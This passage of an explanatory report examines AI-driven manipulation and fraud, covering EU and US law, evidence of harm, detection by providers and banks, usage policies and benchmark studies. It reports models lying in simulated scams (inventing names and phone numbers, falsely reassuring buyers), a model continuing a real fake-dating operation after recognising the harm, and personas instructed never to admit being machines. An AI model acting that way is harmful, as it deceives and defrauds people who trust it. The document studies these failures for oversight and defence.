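Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several conditions are met together:

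- The techniques materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have that aim.
- They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group of people.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also applies only if the harm is significant. Breaking either ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

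Campaign B would clearly meet the harm condition if it used AI in this way. For A, much depends on what it means to harm a group. The group's total loss of $2 million could count as significant harm, or it could be that a group suffers significant harm only if some of its members do. The European Commission's 2025 guidance gives some support to the first view, because the factors it lists include the scale and cumulative effects of the harm as well as its severity, its duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. The guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

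Under the guidance, psychological harm can also be significant. A person who became severely depressed over an invented partner could therefore count under the AI Act, though not under the US sentencing rules, without having lost any money.

Experiments can't directly show that a system meets the harm condition, because researchers aren't allowed to cause participants significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues used small sums of money for this reason. A regulator would need evidence from real users, or a good argument that small effects in a laboratory mean significant harm is reasonably likely outside it.

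### Proving the same lie to thousands of people

Patrice Runner's "psychic" letters were nearly identical, so one copy showed what the scheme had told tens of thousands of people in a week. When everyone receives the same false statement, testimony from a few recipients can serve as evidence about the rest. The Sentencing Commission's primer describes a fraudulent organization with more than 18,000 donors. Prosecutors called six donors who testified that the organizer had misled them, and an appeals court accepted this as part of the proof that there were at least ten victims.

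Courts differ on how much proof of the number of victims they require. In a case about a fake charity, more than 17,000 donors had given $17 million, but the Seventh Circuit required evidence that at least 50 of them had supplied the part for which the defendant was responsible. The Ninth Circuit allows judges to estimate losses but not the number of victims. The District of Columbia Circuit required less in a case about stolen food aid in Liberia. In interviews, three town leaders each referred to more than 100 people who had worked without receiving food, and the court accepted this as proof of at least 250 victims.

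Variation between messages has long been a problem in civil cases too. When the US class action rules took their modern form in 1966, the drafting committee noted that a class action could suit a case in which many people heard similar false statements, but could be unsuitable if what they heard, or how far they relied on it, differed materially.

A language model can hold a different conversation with each of 25,000 people. In the fake dating network, the conversations still shared one falsehood, that the personas were human. A prosecutor could prove that deception from the adverts and the operator's instructions, without comparing the chats.

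Harm across many victims is harder to measure if the operator specifies only a goal and leaves the lies to the model. In Squire's simulated furniture scam, some models invented a name or a phone number for buyers who wanted reassurance. One buyer may have paid because of a false name and another because of a false delivery date. Their conversations may share only the operator's instructions, so what one buyer read doesn't prove what the other read.

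The operator's instructions to the model are good evidence of what the operator wanted, but they don't prove what each target read, because models don't always follow instructions. Investigators who have the chat logs can check a random sample. If 190 out of 200 conversations contain a false claim to be human, the true share among all 25,000 is probably between 91% and 97%. That gives a sound estimate of how many people the operator lied to. To show how many believed the lie and paid because of it, investigators would also need payment records and testimony from some of the victims.

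A sample of this kind might not satisfy a court that refuses to estimate the number of victims. That is a bigger problem for refunds, which go only to victims who appear in the records, than for sentencing, where the highest threshold is 25 people who suffered hardship. Investigators of a very large fraud may be able to find and interview that many.

Measuring the harm also depends on whether anyone kept the conversation logs. A company that provides a model may have copies, but an operator who runs an open-source model on private computers can delete the logs. Investigators then have to rely on messages that victims saved, and many victims are too ashamed to come forward.

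## Who can detect and stop a manipulative campaign

Estimating the total harm of a campaign requires chat logs, adverts, payment records and victims' accounts of what they believed. The same evidence could help stop a campaign while it is running, but no single party holds all of it.

### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
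| Language model | One conversation and its system prompt | The adverts, the payments and the other conversations | Refuse, or warn the target |
| Model provider | Accounts, system prompts and the volume of messages | Anything outside its own service | Ban accounts and alert others |
| Distribution platform | Adverts, profiles and complaints from users | Chats that have moved elsewhere | Remove adverts, apps and profiles |
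| Bank | Payments and some of the accounts that receive them | Why the customer is paying | Question, delay or block a payment |
| Target | One apparent friend | Everyone else the friend is writing to | Ask someone for advice, or report it |

The provider is well placed to detect an operation like the fake dating network because it can see how many characters a customer runs. Someone who tells a single character never to admit to being a machine may be playing a game, but a company that runs thousands of these characters at once is almost certainly not doing so for play.

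Weak signs add up in the same way. Suppose users ask "are you real?" in 2% of conversations on honest role-play apps and in 6% on fraudulent ones. One such question is weak evidence of fraud. But in 1,000 conversations, an honest app would get about 20 such questions and a fraudulent one about 60, and chance would rarely move either number by more than 15.

To use such a signal, the provider has to know what is normal for legitimate apps and which accounts are linked. It also has to search conversations in which people may have confided an illness or a bereavement, so better detection somewhat reduces the targets' privacy.

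Nobody in the table can easily connect a persona to the account behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. An authorised body, such as a police force, places distinctive content, such as an unusual reference number, in a conversation with a suspected AI agent and notes the time. It then asks the provider to search its logs from that period for the same content. The method needs a provider that keeps logs, so it does not work on models that operators run on their own computers.

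For now, companies mostly rely on tip-offs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and uncovered a Cambodian group running romance, investment, gambling and police impersonation scams. Anthropic passed details of the dating network to Apple, Google and other AI companies. Such exchanges matter because, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), operators rarely keep to one platform and sometimes use several models.

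Bans use up an operator's time and money, but they often do not last. In a case unrelated to fraud, Anthropic banned a service that gave researchers covert access to its models, and the people behind it were back within days.

### A request for an outreach template

Someone might ask a model for a message template to send to many people, with blanks for each recipient's name, a recent event in their life and the reason for writing. Nothing in the conversation shows who is asking or who will receive the message.

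The argument for refusing to write a letter template is that a misleading one can harm everyone on the operator's list, not just one person. The model also cannot check how the user fills in the blanks. Even if very few users are dishonest, the harm they do could outweigh the convenience to all the honest ones.

Whether to refuse requests for a template depends on how much fraud refusal would prevent. Suppose that of 100 people who ask, 99 are honest and each saves $20 worth of time, or $1,980 in total. The other one writes to 50,000 people, of whom 100 lose $500 each, or $50,000 in total. Refusing all 100 requests would clearly be right if it prevented the fraud, but a scammer can copy an old letter or download another model, so refusal may prevent very little. On these figures, refusing everyone is worthwhile only if it prevents at least about 4% of the loss.

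It is unclear whether refusals achieve even that. OpenAI doubts that AI-written text is what makes campaigns succeed, which suggests that withholding one template would make little difference. Refusing to carry on thousands of conversations would probably matter more, because without AI a campaign would need staff to hold them.

The main objection to refusing these requests is that honest senders make them too. Clinics remind patients about appointments, charities thank donors and shops tell customers about recalls. Anti-fraud trainers even need deceptive messages, as the German university did when it sent its own staff phishing emails.

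A middle position is for the model to help with the form of a message but refuse to supply false identities, invented relationships or appeals that exploit the recipient's distress, none of which a clinic needs. This rule depends on what the message says, so the model does not have to guess whether the user is honest. It also covers the features that made the vaccination text and the sales persona objectionable on most accounts of manipulation.

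Some models already behave roughly like this. In Squire's simulated furniture scam, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed in its role as the seller in 113 conversations, but in 88 of them it agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until delivery. In half of those 88, it openly declined the script and offered to play an honest seller. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this behavior.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro made the same concession mainly to the most guarded buyers. More trusting buyers usually paid in advance and so had the least protection, although they needed it most.

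The middle position has other weaknesses:

- **Blanks.** A user can ask for an honest-looking form and add the false friendship afterwards.
- **Distress.** A charity for bereaved children has to mention grief. It seems fair to describe someone else's suffering as a reason to give, and much less fair to use the recipient's own bereavement to hurry them into paying. But many messages fall between these.
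- **Training.** A fraud trainer has a good reason to ask for a false identity, and so does a novelist. A provider can check who a customer is before allowing this, but a model has only the customer's word.

The middle position is still the best default for a model because it barely inconveniences honest senders. It does little about the blanks, so the provider also has to watch what accounts do with the messages.

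### What providers' policies prohibit

A provider's usage policy can prohibit conduct that no single conversation reveals. OpenAI's October 2025 policies ban fraud, scams, spam and impersonation, and more generally the use of its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. They also ban political campaigning, even when it is honest.

Google's December 2024 policy bans fraud and undisclosed impersonation intended to deceive. It also forbids users to present AI-generated content as solely human work to deceive others, but allows exceptions for purposes such as education and art. Anthropic's September 2025 policy also bans fraud, and requires businesses with public-facing chatbots to tell customers at the start of each session that they are talking to AI.

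The fake dating network would have broken all three policies. Anthropic's disclosure rule is the easiest to apply because an investigator only has to check whether the notice was there. Under Google's rule, much depends on what the sender intended. For example, someone who signs an AI-drafted apology would break Google's rule only by using the apology to deceive.

### How researchers test models for manipulation

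*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as advising someone on a purchase or a career. Each model had an objective hidden from the user, and each conversation lasted four turns. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the user and also scored the tested model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4, which is about as capable in general, scored lower, so capable models are not necessarily manipulative. No model flatly denied a fact or persisted in a falsehood in any of the 13,000 conversations. Models much more often told users what they wanted to hear.

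The simulated users kept less independent judgement when the adviser scored higher for manipulation (a correlation of −0.89). But the same judge rated both sides of each conversation and could read the adviser's private reasoning. Rating the adviser as manipulative may have made it more likely to rate the user as having given in.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, avoided this problem by scoring behaviour with fixed rules. They tested six models on six tasks over 13,590 runs. In the sales task, for example, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and a program checked the model's answers against the product's true specifications.

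A model that was manipulative in one task was not reliably manipulative in another. Across the first five tasks, the correlation between the models' rankings averaged 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only six models, so manipulativeness may still carry over weakly between tasks, but a strong link is unlikely.

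The causes of manipulation also varied. Product quality mattered most in sales, where an honest answer about a serious defect could lose the sale, while the penalty for lying mattered most in bargaining. Zaman and colleagues propose that difficulty drives false claims about facts, while instructions and incentives drive manipulation through promises and actions. They correctly predicted the pattern in the sixth task, but the difference between the two groups of tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.106). Even so, a developer who tests a model only on selling good products could easily miss how it behaves when selling bad ones.

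In *CogManip* and the sales task, the model itself is the manipulator. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested whether a model would help a user manipulate someone else. Half of its 110 requests came from would-be manipulators. The other half came from people worried about a relationship, because a model that refuses to discuss manipulation also fails people who need help.

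Tan and colleagues built an AI agent on a version of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. The agent gave harmful help with 38 of the 55 manipulative requests. A general instruction to behave safely reduced this only to 33. The researchers then added a filter designed for relationships, which left no harmful replies. In this filter, another model scores each reply and fixed rules block the risky ones.

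The finding of zero harmful replies needs some caution because the same judge produced the scores the filter used to block replies and decided which replies were harmful. A different judge also found no harmful replies, which is better evidence. In the main test, the filter also had information about which requests came from manipulators. Without it, the filter still let no harmful replies through and wrongly blocked only one reply to a person seeking help, who had asked whether a partner's words were manipulative.

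Human raters found it hard to agree on what counted as harmful help. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.90 on whether a reply was a refusal but only 0.49 on whether it was harmful. Advice on winning back someone's attention can be ordinary or harmful depending on the relationship, which the raters could not see.

### The limits of simulated victims

Developers also test models on simulated victims. Squire describes MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which a model playing a con artist tries to get money from another model that has supposedly received $100. Google DeepMind has used a similar test called Money Talks. Both measure how good a model is at getting the money, while Squire's test measures whether a model is willing to run a scam.

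A simulated victim has no savings to lose, is not lonely, and can make mistakes that people would not. One of Squire's simulated buyers received a genuine warning about the scam and dismissed it as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model). The sellers also invented 33 phone numbers, all from a range used in fiction. A person who called them would have found that nobody answered, but the simulated buyers could not call.

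*FraudBench* (2026) tests AI banking agents against simulated fraudulent callers. It avoids using the most safety-trained models as callers because they often refuse to play a fraudster, which would make the banking agents look more secure than they are.

Simulations are most useful for measuring propensity, such as how often a model lies when a sale depends on it. Researchers need human participants to measure efficacy, or whether the manipulation works, as in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

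### Manipulation in developers' risk frameworks

Large developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold for this ability covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

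In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its usage policies, its rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse.

Setting a threshold commits a company to measuring the risk before release, when it can still change the model. But ordinary fraud may never reach the threshold, because a scam can ruin hundreds of people without causing harm on the scale that counts as severe. A framework that restricts only a company's most capable models would also miss small open models, such as the one that Hackenburg and colleagues made about as persuasive as a much larger model.

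### Why a model can pass a fraud test and still serve a fraud

*Cheap Date?* judged leading models robust against romance fraud, yet the fake dating network ran on one of them. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, helps explain this. The researchers asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonating company bosses and identity theft. Each test had 12 fixed requests that followed a crime from planning to expansion. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios.

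In 88.5% of cases, the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% of replies contained material a criminal could have used immediately. The figure was 22.5% for models altered to remove their safeguards, so the safeguards made a difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the AI Security Institute notes that the tests did not cover images, audio or video.

Mai and colleagues tested whether a model would advise a criminal. The dating network only needed something to chat pleasantly with its users. A model that reliably refuses to plan a romance scam can still write the romantic messages for one.

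Mai and colleagues found that models gave more help when a request did not mention a crime, but the difference was fairly small for romance fraud and impersonation. They suggest that the line between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear when a request is about dealing with people. The filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed romance-baiting for a similar reason.

In a few of the network's conversations, Claude had enough context to identify the harm in its reasoning but carried on anyway. Squire saw the same problem in the furniture scam. When a seller stayed in its role, the buyer paid in 48% of conversations where the seller had recognised the scam and 85% where its reasoning showed no sign of this. In some of the conversations where the buyer paid, the seller's reasoning included reassurances that it meant to deliver the furniture, although it had none. Better training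 could fix these failures, but it can't supply missing context, such as what an advert promised.

### Laws that require AI to identify itself

A regulator can enforce a disclosure law without proving manipulation. It only has to show that a company failed to say its chatbot was a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for this duty.

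In the United States, the rules vary by state:

- California has since 2019 banned the use of undisclosed bots to mislead people into buying something or to influence their vote. Since January 2026, it has also required companion chatbots to identify themselves if a reasonable person might take them for human.
- New York has since November 2025 required companion chatbots to give a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

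In Thongbue Wongbandue's case, the notice soon disappeared from the screen. New York's reminders address that problem, but his chat was probably too short to trigger one.

Requiring AI to identify itself protects people from false beliefs about who is writing to them, which fake admirers mostly rely on. This does much less against persuasion, since people in the political experiments changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to AI. Criminals will ignore the rule, but breaking it gives prosecutors a simple charge to bring.

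Manipulation is harder to regulate when a person and an AI system carry it out together, because a law about systems that interact directly with people may not clearly apply. Tan and colleagues point out that an AI system may help a user who then manipulates someone else, without interacting with the target. On the dating network, for example, a model wrote the suggested replies, but gig workers sent them.

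### Platform checks and bank refunds

Platforms can check who is behind a profile or an app, but they have to check the right thing. The dating network's workers could appear on live video, which proved that a person existed but not that the person was writing the messages. Meta's blue tick marked "Billie" as an authentic profile without confirming that Billie was a real woman. App stores also let the dating network publish more than 20 apps. These cases don't show how many frauds such checks prevent, because a fraud blocked at this stage leaves little trace.

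Banks can intervene last, when there is a definite payment to stop. Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for the mule accounts that fraudsters depend on. A firm can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

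In the scheme's first months, firms returned well over four-fifths of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. This figure excludes ineligible losses, such as transfers abroad, and it measures refunds to victims rather than whether fraud fell.

The prospect of a refund may make customers careless about buying a suspiciously cheap phone, but it is unlikely to affect whether they fall in love with a stranger. The limit on refunds is a bigger problem for romance fraud. Anne lost about eight times the British maximum to the fake Brad Pitt.

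A bank that has to share the loss also has a reason to do more than display a warning, which would probably not have stopped someone like Jean Booth. Since October 2024, UK firms have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives them time to contact the customer before the money is gone.
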